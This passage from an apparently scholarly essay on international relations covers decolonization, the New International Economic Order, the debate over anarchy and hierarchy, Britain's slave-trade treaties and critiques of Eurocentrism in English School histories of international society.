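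The wording came from the 1955 Bandung conference of 29 Asian and African states, which had condemned "alien subjugation". Sir John Kotelawala, the prime minister of Ceylon, asked there whether the Soviet satellites in eastern Europe were not colonies too. Basu Mellish thinks the word "alien" let the conference avoid the question, because those countries had their own communist parties and their people had not suffered racial exclusion. Hungarians might have rejected that distinction after Soviet tanks put down their revolution in 1956.

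The term "self-determination" also left the question of minorities inside the new states unsettled. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* describes how the postcolonial world was divided over the term's meaning from the 1940s onwards. Resolution 1514 condemned attempts to break up a country, and when Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, only four African governments recognized it. Martin Wight, who disliked decolonization, complained that the people's will counted for little, since whoever held state power decided the allegiance of everyone inside the borders. Basu Mellish is much more sympathetic, but also observes that the Bandung states did not require a government to be elected.

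### Whose values

Bull thought people had fought for sovereignty, independence, racial equality and economic justice in the name of Western ideas, at least ostensibly. Only the struggle for cultural liberation made him wonder whether they were revolting against Western values as such. He also explained the use of Western ideas politically. People who petition the powerful have to appeal to principles the powerful already profess, so Third World leaders quoted charters that Western governments had written. As these leaders grew stronger, they became freer to use different rhetoric.

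A book review published by the Carnegie Council offers early evidence for this. It describes pan-Islamic and pan-Asian thinkers who at first wanted to work with European governments, because they expected unequal treaties to end once their countries had modernized. According to the review, this attitude changed in the years after 1882, when racial theories were spreading in the West.

Many Western governments resisted self-determination, so it is odd to call it a Western value. In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Churchill and Roosevelt endorsed the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. A month later Churchill told parliament that they had been thinking mainly of the nations under Nazi rule. Getachew argues that anticolonial leaders therefore had to reinvent the principle. Woodrow Wilson's version had been compatible with racial hierarchy, and they turned it into a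 right against domination. They also wanted to change the world around the new states, because stronger countries could still dominate a formally independent one. Nkrumah wanted an African union to protect against this, and Eric Williams of Trinidad wanted a Caribbean federation for the same reason.

Getachew describes these leaders' aims better than Bull does, but neither plan worked. The West Indies Federation broke up in 1962, four years after it began, because Jamaicans had voted to leave. The sovereign state survived instead, as Bull's account would predict. Basu Mellish, in *UN Resolution 1514*, takes a position between Bull and Getachew, finding both a break with colonial ideas of sovereignty and a good deal of continuity.

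Bull himself doubted that the ideas were exclusively Western, and he warned against treating Western ideals as a description of Western practice. Akami, in *Reading Room*, would drop the label altogether because, she argues, it helps people who use anti-Western slogans to justify violence and the abuse of rights.

### Whether shared rules were thinning

Basu Mellish cites a 2017 essay in which Ian Hall revisits Bull's chapter and stresses the early English School's concern that expansion was diluting the ideas that held international society together. In his 2012 book, Hall shows how differently the school's members reacted. Wight compared the Bandung states to the Axis powers because he thought resentment drove both. Watson thought little had changed, since a core of strong states still surrounded itself with weak ones. Bull regarded national independence as almost natural but was uneasy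 about what the new governments might do with it, and especially about the doctrine that wars of national liberation were just. He thought Western governments had to accommodate the Third World, but Ayson (2012) points out in *Order Through Justice?* that this did not mean he expected the change to be for the better.

Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, also doubts more generally that Bull's theory stands up to scrutiny. According to the summary in E-IR's *Author profile* of Hall, Bull's best-known book is more important for what it reveals about Western anxieties in the late 1970s. But Bull could have shared those anxieties and still been right, and the new states' conduct is better evidence of whether he was right than his state of mind.

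Bull had some reason to worry about the law on force. In December 1961 India took Goa from Portugal by force, arguing that colonial rule was a continuing aggression, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling on India to withdraw. If a government can decide for itself that a neighbour's long-standing rule over a territory is an act of aggression, the ban on force does not restrain it much. But the doctrine of national liberation also brought more fighting under the laws of war. In 1977 governments agreed, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to treat wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. This extended the fuller rules on prisoners and civilians to wars that colonial powers had treated as internal matters.

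The immunity of diplomats came under attack in November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and their government supported them. The Security Council, whose members then included the Soviet Union, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Kuwait, unanimously called for the hostages' release. The rule survived because governments that agreed on little else wanted their own envoys to be safe. They agreed much less on what rich states owed to poor ones.

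### The New International Economic Order

Developing countries formed a bloc called the Group of 77 at a UN trade conference in 1964. Bull noticed that in the 1960s they described the relationship between rich and poor countries as a partnership, but by the mid-1970s both sides were treating it as a fight over shares of the world's product. Oil exporters had quadrupled their price in 1973–74, and exporters of other raw materials hoped to do something similar.

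On 1 May 1974 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order without a vote. Its supporters wanted better and steadier prices for raw materials, easier access to Western markets and technology, and control over foreign companies. In December the Assembly passed a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with Britain, West Germany and the United States voting against. The charter allowed a government that nationalized foreign property to settle the compensation under its own law, much as Carlos Calvo had wanted.

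Getachew considers the New International Economic Order the most ambitious attempt to remake the world order, because it tried to give the new states the economic independence that legal sovereignty had not brought them. Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica compared poor countries to workers and wanted something like an international welfare state.

The programme had a few results. In 1975 the European Community agreed to compensate 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states when their earnings from certain exports fell. Oil-producing governments took over foreign companies' concessions, although mostly through their own laws and bargaining power. The central proposal largely failed. UN officials had wanted a fund of about six billion dollars to buy up raw materials and keep their prices steady, but in 1980 governments agreed on a much smaller one, which did not start until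 1989 and finances development projects instead. Copper exporters also failed to raise the price of copper, partly because buyers could use other metals and scrap.

In 1974 Manley's government in Jamaica imposed a levy on bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, and its revenue from bauxite rose several times over. But the mining companies shifted production to other countries, and by 1977 Jamaica was borrowing from the IMF on the IMF's terms. Leaders of 22 rich and poor countries met at Cancún in October 1981 but reached no substantial agreement. Ten months later Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, and many of the governments that had demanded new rules soon accepted the creditors' conditions.

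A majority in the General Assembly could make colonial rule illegitimate but had no power to raise the price of copper. Bull's argument about rivalry helps explain why. The Soviet Union had competed with the West for the friendship of independence movements, but it had much less to offer in trade and finance, and it blamed the West for the poverty left by colonialism. Western governments therefore had no serious rival pressing them to offer better terms. Poor countries were also divided, because higher oil prices badly hurt importers such as India and Tanzania.

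Bull admitted that the distribution of wealth and power fell far short of Third World hopes, but he thought the revolt had had "a measure of success" compared with 1900. Hall finds it ironic that Watson, who had defended the way Britain left its colonies, ended up agreeing with radical critics that decolonization had done little to change relations between the West and its former colonies. The claim that little changed goes too far, because European governments sent warships to Venezuela over its debts in 1902, whereas Mexico in its 1982 debt crisis had to deal only with bankers and the IMF.

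## Whether the historical order was anarchy or hierarchy

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether to describe the world mainly by its anarchy or by its hierarchy. Venezuela in 1902 and Mexico in 1982 fit both descriptions, because neither had a government above it but both had to deal with powerful creditors. Most critics of the expansion thesis prefer hierarchy. Historians who start from anarchy ask how states kept order among themselves, while those who start from hierarchy ask who ruled whom.

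### What anarchy means

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known definition of anarchy in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He classified political systems by how their parts relate to one another. Inside a state, some people have the right to command and others have a duty to obey, which Waltz called hierarchy. Among states, nobody has such a right or duty, which he called anarchy. He admitted that real societies mix the two but thought theory needed only these two types. Since states under anarchy cannot count on others for protection, he expected each to look after itself and to resist any state that threatened to dominate.

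*Anarchy in International Relations*, a survey of the concept, distinguishes three meanings of anarchy: the lack of a common superior, disorder, and a horizontal relation between nominally equal states. Bull, like Waltz, meant only the first, and his theory depends on distinguishing it from disorder. Much of the argument about hierarchy comes from confusing the lack of a common superior with equality. In 1900 Britain, Russia, China and Zanzibar had no common superior, but they were not even formally equal. British consuls tried British subjects in China, and Zanzibar had been a British protectorate for ten years.

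### What hierarchy means

David Lake, an American political scientist, defines hierarchy as legitimate authority. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he describes a bargain in which a dominant state provides order and a subordinate state accepts a duty to comply with some of its commands. He measured American authority over other countries using factors such as the number of American troops stationed there and the country's dependence on American trade. He found that countries under more American authority spent less on their own defence.

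Lake's definition fits colonial history awkwardly, because an empire is hierarchical in his sense only if its subjects accept a duty to obey. In 1901, for example, the United States refused to end its military occupation of Cuba until the Cubans granted it a right to intervene in their country. Cuba's constitutional convention agreed by 16 votes to 11. Because the delegates' alternative was continued occupation, it is hard to say how far the resulting relationship rested on authority rather than coercion.

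Lawyers can avoid this problem by asking what rights each state has. Gerry Simpson, in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), divides sovereign equality into equal standing before a court, an equal say in making the law, and an equal right to exist and choose one's own institutions. A state can have one of these without the others. Belgium has the same standing as the United States before the International Court of Justice, but unlike the United States, it cannot veto a Security Council resolution. Simpson traces such legal privileges for great powers to the Congress of Vienna in 1815. He also describes states that lost rights because others judged them uncivilized or criminal.

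Jack Donnelly (2006) used such inequalities to argue that Waltz was wrong to treat anarchy and hierarchy as opposites. Protectorates and great-power privileges have existed for centuries without a world government. Even European members of international society could have restricted rights. In 1839 the great powers recognized Belgium's independence but required it to be permanently neutral, so it could not form alliances.

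The broadest definition of hierarchy includes rankings that nobody has written into law. Bially Mattern and Zarakol explain in *Hierarchies in World Politics* (2016) that hierarchies rank other actors as well as states. People can be ranked by race, gender or civilization without anyone giving an order. This definition covers Japan's position at the Paris Peace Conference, although no government had authority over Japan.

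*After Anarchy* (2025), a Duck of Minerva blog post on the discipline's basic concepts, calls the recent work on hierarchy "rather capacious". If every lasting inequality counts as hierarchy, there has never been a world without it, and calling the nineteenth-century order hierarchical does not distinguish it from any other. The claim is informative only if a historian specifies whether some states had authority over others, greater legal rights, or higher status.

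### Anarchy among members, hierarchy over outsiders

Anarchy is a property of a group of states, while authority and unequal rights are relations between particular polities, so the same world can contain both. Britain and France, for example, had no common superior, yet each ruled other peoples.

Anarchy and hierarchy were both present at Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. A French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand occupied it in July 1898 and obtained a treaty of protection from the ruler of the local Shilluk people. In September a much larger British and Egyptian force arrived and demanded that the French leave. No court could settle the dispute, and both governments prepared for war. The French backed down because they were weaker at sea and worried about Germany. In March 1899 the two governments agreed on a boundary between their spheres of influence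 without the Shilluk taking part.

Waltz's theory explains the French retreat well, but it does not explain why a British and a French minister could decide the fate of the Shilluk's country. A theory of hierarchy would start from that question, but it would not easily explain why France gave way.

Anarchy among the colonial powers could also make their rule over others harder to escape. Because there was no authority above Britain and France, colonized peoples usually had no court outside the empire in which to challenge them. But rivalry among the powers sometimes helped outsiders, as Bull observed of the Cold War. It had helped Ethiopia earlier, when Emperor Menelik II armed his troops against Italy with rifles from competing European suppliers.

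Scholars therefore often do not have to choose between anarchy and hierarchy, but they do when they ask which relation better explains a particular event or claim that one made the other possible.

### The slave-trade treaties

Britain's treaties against the slave trade show how governments ranked polities that had no common superior. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807. During the Napoleonic Wars, the navy could stop foreign slave ships under the wartime right to search neutral vessels, but that right ended with the peace. In 1817 Sir William Scott, a British admiralty judge, ruled in the case of the French ship *Le Louis* that states were equal, so even Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world, could not search another state's ships in peacetime without that state's consent.

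The British government therefore sought consent from one government after another. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, counts 45 treaties against the slave trade between 1817 and 1845, with at least 31 parties. Britain's preferred terms let each side's warships visit and search the other's merchant ships and detain suspected slavers. A mixed commission, with members from both countries, then decided whether the capture was lawful. The Anglo-Dutch *Treaty concerning the slave trade* of 1818, for example, allowed either navy to visit ships "of the Two Nations" on reasonable suspicion.

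The two sides were less equal in practice than in the text. The Anglo-Dutch commission in Surinam, a Dutch colony, tried only one ship, while the one in Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone, tried 21. The formal equality still mattered, because governments could bargain over the terms. In 1831 France accepted a right of search only in certain waters, and kept the trial of French ships in its own courts. The United States refused a mutual right of search until 1862, because Americans remembered how the British navy had forced their sailors into service. Chile, Argentina, Uruguay, Bolivia and Ecuador accepted Britain's terms but refused to host commissions or appoint members to those in Sierra Leone.

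Seven of the treaties that Brito counts were with African chiefs, who promised not to permit the export of slaves. The terms of Britain's treaty with Lagos, a few years later, were very different from the Dutch terms. In December 1851 British warships bombarded the town, drove out its ruler, Kosoko, and restored his rival Akitoye. On 1 January 1852 Akitoye signed a treaty that let British officers seize Lagos boats carrying slaves and let Britain use force on his territory if the trade continued. He also had to protect missionaries and abolish human sacrifice. Lagos received no right to search British ships and no seat on a court.

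British officials sometimes planned to obtain treaties without force. *Africa Before the Scramble* reproduces instructions from 1841 for negotiators to ask a reluctant chief to consult his elders, and to avoid any hint that refusal would lead to war. But a treaty a chief signed freely could still give him fewer rights than a European government would have received.

The navy's rules made a similar distinction. In 1844 the Admiralty told its captains never to search a ship within the jurisdiction of a foreign "civilised" state without permission from the local authorities. But in waters that belonged to no civilized state, captains had orders to stop African boats carrying slaves for export. A West African king's authority over his coast therefore did not protect it as Portuguese or Brazilian authority would have. Another set of naval orders, *Instructions for the guidance of the captains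 and commanding officers*, refers in its full title to "the kings and chiefs of uncivilized states". British officials evidently thought a polity could be a state and still rank below civilized ones.

Keene (2007), in *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, compared the treaties Britain made with four groups: European maritime powers, new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa, and "Native Chiefs" on the west African coast. He finds that a legal doctrine from the late eighteenth century was decisive in making the terms vary, although the strength of the other party also had some influence. Lawyers had begun to give treaties more importance as a source of international law, and they distinguished a "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples".

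Hamburg and Muscat support Keene's explanation, because Muscat was the stronger naval power but Hamburg got the more equal treaty. Hamburg was a merchant city with no real navy, but in 1837 it and the other Hanseatic cities obtained a mutual right of search and kept trials in their own courts. Said bin Sultan, the ruler of Muscat and Zanzibar, had a fleet and in 1836 gave the British king a 74-gun warship. But his 1822 treaty let British warships seize his subjects' vessels if they carried slaves beyond a line across the Indian Ocean, and it gave him no matching right.

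In 1839 Haiti, whose independence the United States still refused to recognize, joined the same kind of arrangement as Denmark and the Hanseatic cities. In this case, at least, British officials ranked a black republic by its legal status rather than by the colour of its people.

The distinction between civilized and barbarous polities largely determined the form of the treaties, but strength better explains how Britain treated weaker "civilized" states that refused to cooperate. When Portugal would not agree to a new treaty in 1839, Parliament authorized the seizure of Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent. It did the same with Brazilian slave ships in 1845, after Brazil let the search provisions of its treaty lapse. Nobody in London proposed treating the United States this way.

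The treaties are good evidence that a polity's rank was partly a product of law. British negotiators used different forms for different kinds of polity, and each treaty gave later officials a precedent for treating that polity in the same way. Britain had to persuade the French and the Americans while it was giving orders in Lagos, so the evidence does not support the idea of a single chain of command.

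### Hobson's stronger claim

John Hobson, a British scholar of international relations, goes further than Keene or Donnelly. Hobson (2014), in *The Twin Self-Delusions of IR*, argues that hierarchy, and not anarchy, is the core concept of international relations as an academic discipline. He gave the argument as a keynote address for a special issue of Millennium on the standard of civilization. Put in steps, with help from his earlier work and with an unstated final premise supplied, it runs roughly as follows:

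1. The discipline claims to study legally equal sovereign states under anarchy.
2. Most of its theorists have actually given Western states full sovereignty and other peoples a conditional sovereignty or none.
3. Western governments ordered much of the world in the same way, first through colonies and later through intervention and conditions on aid.
4. The equality of Western states was therefore a privilege within a larger hierarchy.
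5. The core concept of the discipline should be the relation that governed most of the world.

The second step is about what scholars wrote and the third is about what governments did, so evidence for one does not establish the other. A racist professor could describe the rivalry between Britain and France accurately, and an egalitarian one could overlook the colonies. Hobson's charge that the discipline is Eurocentric depends mainly on the second step, but a history of international order depends on the third and fourth.

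In 2005, Hobson and J. C. Sharman had made a more moderate argument, that formal hierarchies had existed since 1648 within a larger system with no common superior. This fits the slave-trade treaties better than the 2014 argument does, because it allows for both the bargaining with France and the coercion of Lagos.

The final premise is also doubtful. Duck of Minerva lists two other candidates for the discipline's central concept. Justin Rosenberg prefers "multiplicity", the fact that many societies coexist and influence one another. Philip Cerny prefers "heterarchy", in which partial hierarchies overlap and compete across borders. The European bondholders who collected Ottoman taxes are an example of heterarchy. The post also raises the question of whether the discipline needs a single foundation. If it does not, Hobson could be right that scholars neglected hierarchy but wrong to give it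 the place that Waltz gave anarchy.

### Land, people and wars in 1914

The share of the world under colonial rule is a rough test of Hobson's third step. In his pamphlet *Imperialism* (1917), Lenin compiled figures for 1914 from geographers' tables. Colonies covered about 75 million of the world's 134 million square kilometres (56 per cent) and contained about 569 million of its 1,657 million people (34 per cent).

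Lenin had a political purpose, and he counted Russia's Asian territories as colonies. Without them, the colonial share falls to 43 per cent of the land and 32 per cent of the population. The population share falls less because few people lived in Siberia or central Asia. The historian D. K. Fieldhouse's more familiar figure, 84 per cent of the world's land, includes Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States, so it does not measure colonial rule in 1914.

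About a third of humanity lived in colonies in 1914. Lenin placed another 22 per cent in "semi-colonies", by which he meant China, Persia and Turkey. Hobson can claim that most people lived under some form of international hierarchy only if he includes these three countries, whose governments had unequal legal rights but still ran most of their own affairs. His claim is reasonable if hierarchy means unequal rights, but not if it means colonial government. Under either definition, a theory that leaves out the colonies is an incomplete account of the international order of 1914.

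A realist would reply that the relations that decided the largest wars matter more than the number of colonial subjects. About nine million soldiers died in the First World War, which began when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia and spread as the great powers supported their allies. Colonial rivalry had damaged relations between some of these governments, but it was not the immediate cause. In 1913 British and German diplomats had initialled an agreement on how to divide Portugal's African colonies if Portugal could no longer hold them. The war's outcome determined who would rule Germany's colonies, so in this case a conflict among the great powers reshaped the colonial hierarchy.

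The reply is strong for the two world wars but does not hold for the century before. The Taiping civil war in China (1850–1864) probably killed at least 20 million people, far more than the Napoleonic Wars. British and French forces helped the Chinese government near the end, but rivalry among the great powers neither caused nor decided the war.

Hierarchy also affected how the First World War was fought and who fought in it. In August 1914 the British viceroy announced, without consulting Indian representatives, that India was at war, and more than a million Indians served overseas. A theory of anarchy can explain why Britain needed soldiers, but not why a government in London could send men from Punjab to fight in France and Mesopotamia.

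### Watson's range

Adam Watson wrote about hierarchy before Hobson accused the discipline of hiding it. In *The Evolution of International Society* (1992), he placed relations between polities on a range from independence through hegemony and dominion to empire, with one government having more control over another at each step.

An independent government makes its own decisions at home and abroad. Under hegemony, a stronger power largely determines other states' external relations but leaves them to govern themselves. Afghanistan was close to this between 1880 and 1919, when the British controlled the amir's foreign policy but he ruled his own country. Under dominion, the stronger power also determines part of the internal government. After Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, the Egyptian ruler and his ministers stayed in office, but the British consul-general told them what to do. This arrangement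 resembles the divisible sovereignty that Keene found in India and Java. In an empire, the centre governs directly, as Britain did in Hong Kong through a governor sent from London.

Watson regarded complete independence and complete empire as theoretical extremes. He compared the history of international systems to a pendulum that tends to swing back from either end, though Costa Buranelli notes that Watson wrote more often of a spectrum. Costa Buranelli also quotes Watson's later book, *The Limits of Independence* (1997), where he called the belief that all states are alike enough to belong to one set "more than a fallacy" and described it as a myth that distorts our judgment.

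Bull had thought about hierarchy too, although less broadly. In *The Anarchical Society* he distinguished great powers that habitually used force against their smaller neighbours from those that used it reluctantly and those that could lead without it. Critics would therefore be wrong to say that the English School had no concept of hierarchy. The complaint is fairer against *The Expansion of International Society*, which Bull and Watson organized around the entry of new members rather than degrees of control.

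Watson's range works best for one relationship at a time. In 1900 Britain's relations with France were near one end and its rule over Hong Kong was at the other, so a single position for the whole system would describe neither. The pendulum is also hard to test, because Watson did not say how far a system could move in one direction before it had to turn back. His range measures control, so it omits differences in rank where one state does not control another. Japan in 1919 belongs at the independent end, regardless of how Hughes and Wilson ranked its people.

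The range still describes a country such as Egypt more precisely than a list of members does. Britain turned its occupation into a formal protectorate in 1914. In 1922 it declared Egypt independent but kept responsibility for Egyptian defence and for imperial communications through the Suez Canal. Egypt joined the League of Nations in 1937, while British troops were still in the country. The last of them left the Canal Zone in June 1956, a few months before Britain and France invaded.

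## The charge of Eurocentrism and the revised histories

Bull and Watson admitted that their history centred on Europe, and they attributed this to the historical record. Later scholars have re-examined that record, especially for the centuries before 1800, and usually present their findings as a correction of Eurocentrism. But critics use the word for several complaints. *Inadvertent reproduction of Eurocentrism in IR* (Tolay, 2021) describes a Eurocentric view as one that places Europe ahead of everyone else, at the centre and at the top. A historian could be right to put Europe ahead in 1880 and wrong to do so in 1600, but even being ahead would not make Europe the proper standard for judging other societies.

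Four charges bear on the expansion thesis, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Historians treat Europeans as the only people who made international society. A critic needs to find outcomes that non-Europeans decided, since showing that they were present is not enough.
2. Historians think Europe's institutions were home-grown. The evidence would be a borrowing that can be traced, or an institution that changed because of dealings outside Europe. Mere resemblance proves little.
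3. Historians take European standards as the measure of everyone. This charge is about judgement, so it calls for a comparison that comes out differently by another society's standards.
4. Historians stretch European dominance too far back. Dates can largely settle this, because it depends on who could coerce whom, where and when.

### Hobson and Kayaoglu

John Hobson makes the charge at length in *The Eurocentric Conception of World Politics* (2012), which covers Western international theory since 1760. He finds that many Eurocentric writers granted non-Europeans "conditional agency", meaning that Asian societies could develop by themselves once Europeans had supplied the right institutions. Postcolonial scholars often assume that such writers denied non-Europeans any agency. Hobson's term describes the second part of Bull and Watson's volume rather well. The Chinese and Japanese officials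 in it make real decisions, but mostly about whether and how to adopt European practices.

Hobson (2012), in *Eurocentrism, Racism*, a reply to readers of the book, insists that Eurocentrism and racism are different things. He had once called modern Eurocentrism a disguised racism, but he came to think this was bad history, since Karl Marx thought Europe led the world without believing in the biological theories of his day. He also came to think it was bad tactics, because a scholar accused of both can show that he is no racist and then feel he has answered the whole charge. A Eurocentric historian does not have to admire Europe either. Hobson's example is the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who considered capitalism a disgrace rather than an achievement. On Hobson's reading, Wallerstein attributed nearly all the power in world history to the West so that he could hold it responsible for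 nearly all the harm.

Turan Kayaoglu's *Westphalian Eurocentrism in International Relations Theory* (2010) concentrates on the story that European states created an orderly society in 1648 while the rest of the world remained outside it. He argues that nineteenth-century lawyers used this story to justify excluding non-European states, and that scholars of international relations later repeated it. In this story, other peoples could only receive order from Europe, so there is little reason to look for rules that Europeans and Asians made together. His argument therefore combines the complaints about agency and origins, although the evidence for each is quite different.

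### When Europeans became dominant

The charge about dates has the best support. *Perpetuating Eurocentrism*, a study of international relations textbooks, uses "tempocentrism" for the habit of treating the past as an extension of the present, which makes Western dominance look normal and inevitable.

Shogo Suzuki, Yongjin Zhang and Joel Quirk edited *International Orders in the Early Modern World* (2014) to show what relations looked like before European dominance. The contributors compare European dealings with the Mongols, China, Japan and African rulers, among others, and find that Europeans fitted into orders run by others. Zhang calls the Europeans who came to China between 1513 and 1793 supplicants. In 1793 the British envoy Lord Macartney asked for a resident embassy in Beijing and access to more ports, and the Qianlong emperor refused every request. African rulers could also set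 the terms. In 1703, when England and the Dutch were at war with France, the king of Whydah, a slave-trading port in what is now Benin, made the traders of all three nations agree not to fight one another there.

Many historians have attributed European expansion to better armies. Geoffrey Parker argues that artillery, new kinds of fortress and drilled infantry transformed war in Europe after 1500 and gave Europeans an advantage abroad. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman tests this claim against campaigns in the Americas, Africa and Asia and finds that it fails for the period before about 1750. Europeans seldom sent such armies overseas. They went in small, often privately financed parties and won with the help of local allies and, in the Americas, epidemics.

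Europeans often lost to strong opponents. The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662 after besieging a modern European fortress. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb in 1686, and by 1690 it was asking his pardon and paying a fine of 150,000 rupees. In 1698 Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese.

Sharman's case is weaker at sea. Portuguese ships with heavy guns defeated a larger fleet off Diu, in western India, in 1509, and Portugal then made Asian merchants buy passes to sail unmolested. Sharman replies that the great Asian rulers lived off taxes on land and cared little who controlled the sea. That explains why Europeans could stay in Asia without being strong there, but a merchant from Gujarat who had to buy a pass was still coerced.

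The revision also doesn't change the date of the conquest of Mexico and Peru, whoever did most of the fighting. That conquest helped fund trade in Asia, where Europeans dealt on Asian terms and paid for much of what they bought in China and India with silver from American mines.

In *The Global Transformation* (2015), Barry Buzan and George Lawson date the great change in world politics to the nineteenth century, comparing world politics before and after the years from 1776 to 1914. They attribute the difference to industry, to bureaucratic states that could tax and organize their populations, and to ideologies of progress such as liberalism, nationalism and scientific racism. These reinforced one another and gave European governments a power advantage that their predecessors had lacked. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that China and India made more than half of the world's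 manufactured goods in 1750 and less than a tenth in 1900.

Buzan and Lawson date European dominance to a shorter period but confirm how great it was during that period. Their account seriously undermines any history that treats 1500 or 1648 as the start of a Western world, but it corrects much less of what Gong and Suganami wrote about China and Japan after 1840.

### Company-states

In *International Order in Diversity* (2015), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman compare the powers around the Indian Ocean. They set out to explain why the Portuguese crown's possessions, the Dutch and English companies, and the Mughal Empire coexisted for a very long time without converging, when Waltz expected competing states to copy whatever worked and so become more alike.

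Phillips and Sharman explain this partly by what each side wanted. The Europeans cared about trade by sea and the Mughals about land and the people who farmed it, so both could often get what they wanted. Both were also used to layered authority, shared among several bodies. Asian rulers could give foreigners a place in their own order, and Europeans adapted to local custom to keep that place. In 1765, for example, the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal. The Company had defeated him in battle the year before, so he had little choice, but it still wanted the office in his name. It governed Bengal as a corporation under a British charter and, formally, as a Mughal official.

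*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by the same authors, examines why company-states, trading firms with sovereign powers, arose and disappeared. Rulers who could not afford to fight and govern on the other side of the world let investors take the risk. The results varied. The Dutch West India Company lost Brazil in 1654 after Portuguese settlers rebelled against it, while the Hudson's Bay Company kept its territory in North America until 1870. Governments eventually had the money and officials to rule directly, and people came to think that a business should not make war. Yet European governments chartered new companies to take over parts of Africa in the 1880s, when direct rule again looked expensive.

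This is awkward for a theory in which the members of international society are states. The East India Company could sign treaties and fight wars, but no European court received its ambassadors as those of an equal. It was neither a member of European international society nor an outsider to it. Basu Mellish tries to account for such cases by distinguishing the subjects of international society, the bodies whose legal personality it recognizes, from the agents who act for them. He also says that work on expansion had not yet considered the companies' separate interests. That may be true of the English School, but Phillips and Sharman had already considered them.

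The companies also complicate the charge about agency. Because they were European, including them in the history does not in itself give non-Europeans a larger part. But the East India Company conquered India mainly with Indian soldiers and borrowed heavily from Indian bankers, which supports Sharman's argument that Europeans could not have done it alone.

### Whether the institutions were home-grown

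Hobson's earlier book, *The Eastern Origins of Western Civilisation* (2004), argues that Europeans rose by borrowing from China, India and the Islamic world. Gunpowder and the compass, for example, were Chinese inventions. But this is evidence about the sources of European power, while the expansion thesis is about institutions. Europeans could have borrowed technology from China and still invented their own diplomacy.

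E-International Relations' *From Mythification to Eurocentrism* makes a more relevant criticism, that the usual history of sovereignty ignores Europe's dealings with the Middle East and Asia and the conquest of the Americas, all of which began well before 1648. The best examples involve the Ottoman Empire. In 1532 the sultan's army was marching towards Vienna, and Charles V needed the Protestant princes' help against it. At Nuremberg he agreed to suspend legal proceedings against them over religion until a church council could meet. Pressure from a Muslim power outside the agreement thus contributed to religious toleration among German rulers.

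Extraterritorial jurisdiction, one of the main instruments of European domination, even more clearly began as an institution of other people's empires. Byzantine emperors and later Ottoman sultans let foreign merchants live under their own consuls' law. Rulers granted this as a favour they could revoke, much as the Ottomans let Christian and Jewish subjects settle many of their own disputes. In the nineteenth century, European governments treated the favour as a right that the sultan could not revoke, and they demanded similar rights in China and Japan.

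Resident embassies fit Bull and Watson's account better. Italian governments developed them among themselves in the fifteenth century. The historian Daniel Goffman argues, plausibly, that the Italians drew on the experience of their consuls in Ottoman ports, but the sultans sent no resident ambassador to Europe until 1793. The deliberate balance of power also has no well-documented non-European source.

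Barry Buzan and Richard Little accept much of this and keep a revised expansion story. In *The Historical Expansion of International Society*, they report the criticism that European international society was spreading while it was still forming, so encounters abroad changed it as well as the people it reached. They still describe a new kind of society that emerged in early modern Europe and grew to cover the planet, partly through force and partly because people elsewhere made sovereignty and nationalism their own. This version depends on Europe having been the main place where the society's institutions came together, though not on Europeans having worked alone. The evidence supports that role for Europe in the case of embassies and the balance of power.

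### Asian orders by their own measure

Ayşe Zarakol's *Before the West* (2022) starts with Chinggis Khan and follows three successive orders across Asia. The Mongol empire and its successor khanates formed the first, in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The second centred on Timur's empire and early Ming China, and the third on the Ottomans, the Safavids of Persia and the Mughals. She finds that their rulers shared an idea of sovereignty that went back to the Mongols. A great ruler personally held supreme authority, above priests and jurists, and proved his right to it by conquering much of the world. Later rulers also claimed that the stars had marked them out. Zarakol connects the end of the third order to the upheavals of the seventeenth century, so in her account it was weakening before Europeans were strong enough to replace it.

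By Ottoman standards, some of the candidates for admission were European. Charles V called himself emperor, but the Ottomans refused him the title, and the peace of 1533 ranked his brother Ferdinand, who ruled Austria and claimed Hungary, with the sultan's grand vizier. The sultan agreed to treat the Habsburg emperor as his equal only in 1606, after another long war. An Ottoman historian could have described this as Austria's entry into the society of true sovereigns. The charge about standards calls for this kind of reversal, which shows that "entry" depends on whose ranking a historian adopts.

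Zarakol refutes the idea that centralized sovereignty was a European invention, but her findings are weaker evidence against the claim that Europe was unusual. Rulers who each claimed the whole world had little use for legal equality, and Bull and Watson had already contrasted Europe with regions where one ruler claimed authority over the rest. It is uncertain how far her orders meet Bull's definition of a society. The Ottomans, Safavids and Mughals exchanged embassies and competed for greatness by similar standards, but sharing those standards does not amount to running institutions together, which Bull's definition requires.

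Putting Asia at the centre also does not by itself remove hierarchy. Tolay distinguishes "decentring", which means no longer telling the story around Europe, from "dehierarchising", which means no longer ranking Europe above others. In a study of how Turkish governments criticized the Eurocentric order in their migration policy over some twenty years, she found that they sometimes replaced Europe with a new centre or inverted the old ranking. Zarakol's book mainly decentres Europe. The great rulers she describes were conquerors too, and the people of Baghdad, which the Mongols sacked in 1258, had no more say in the Mongol order than Africans had in the European one.

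### From expansion to globalization

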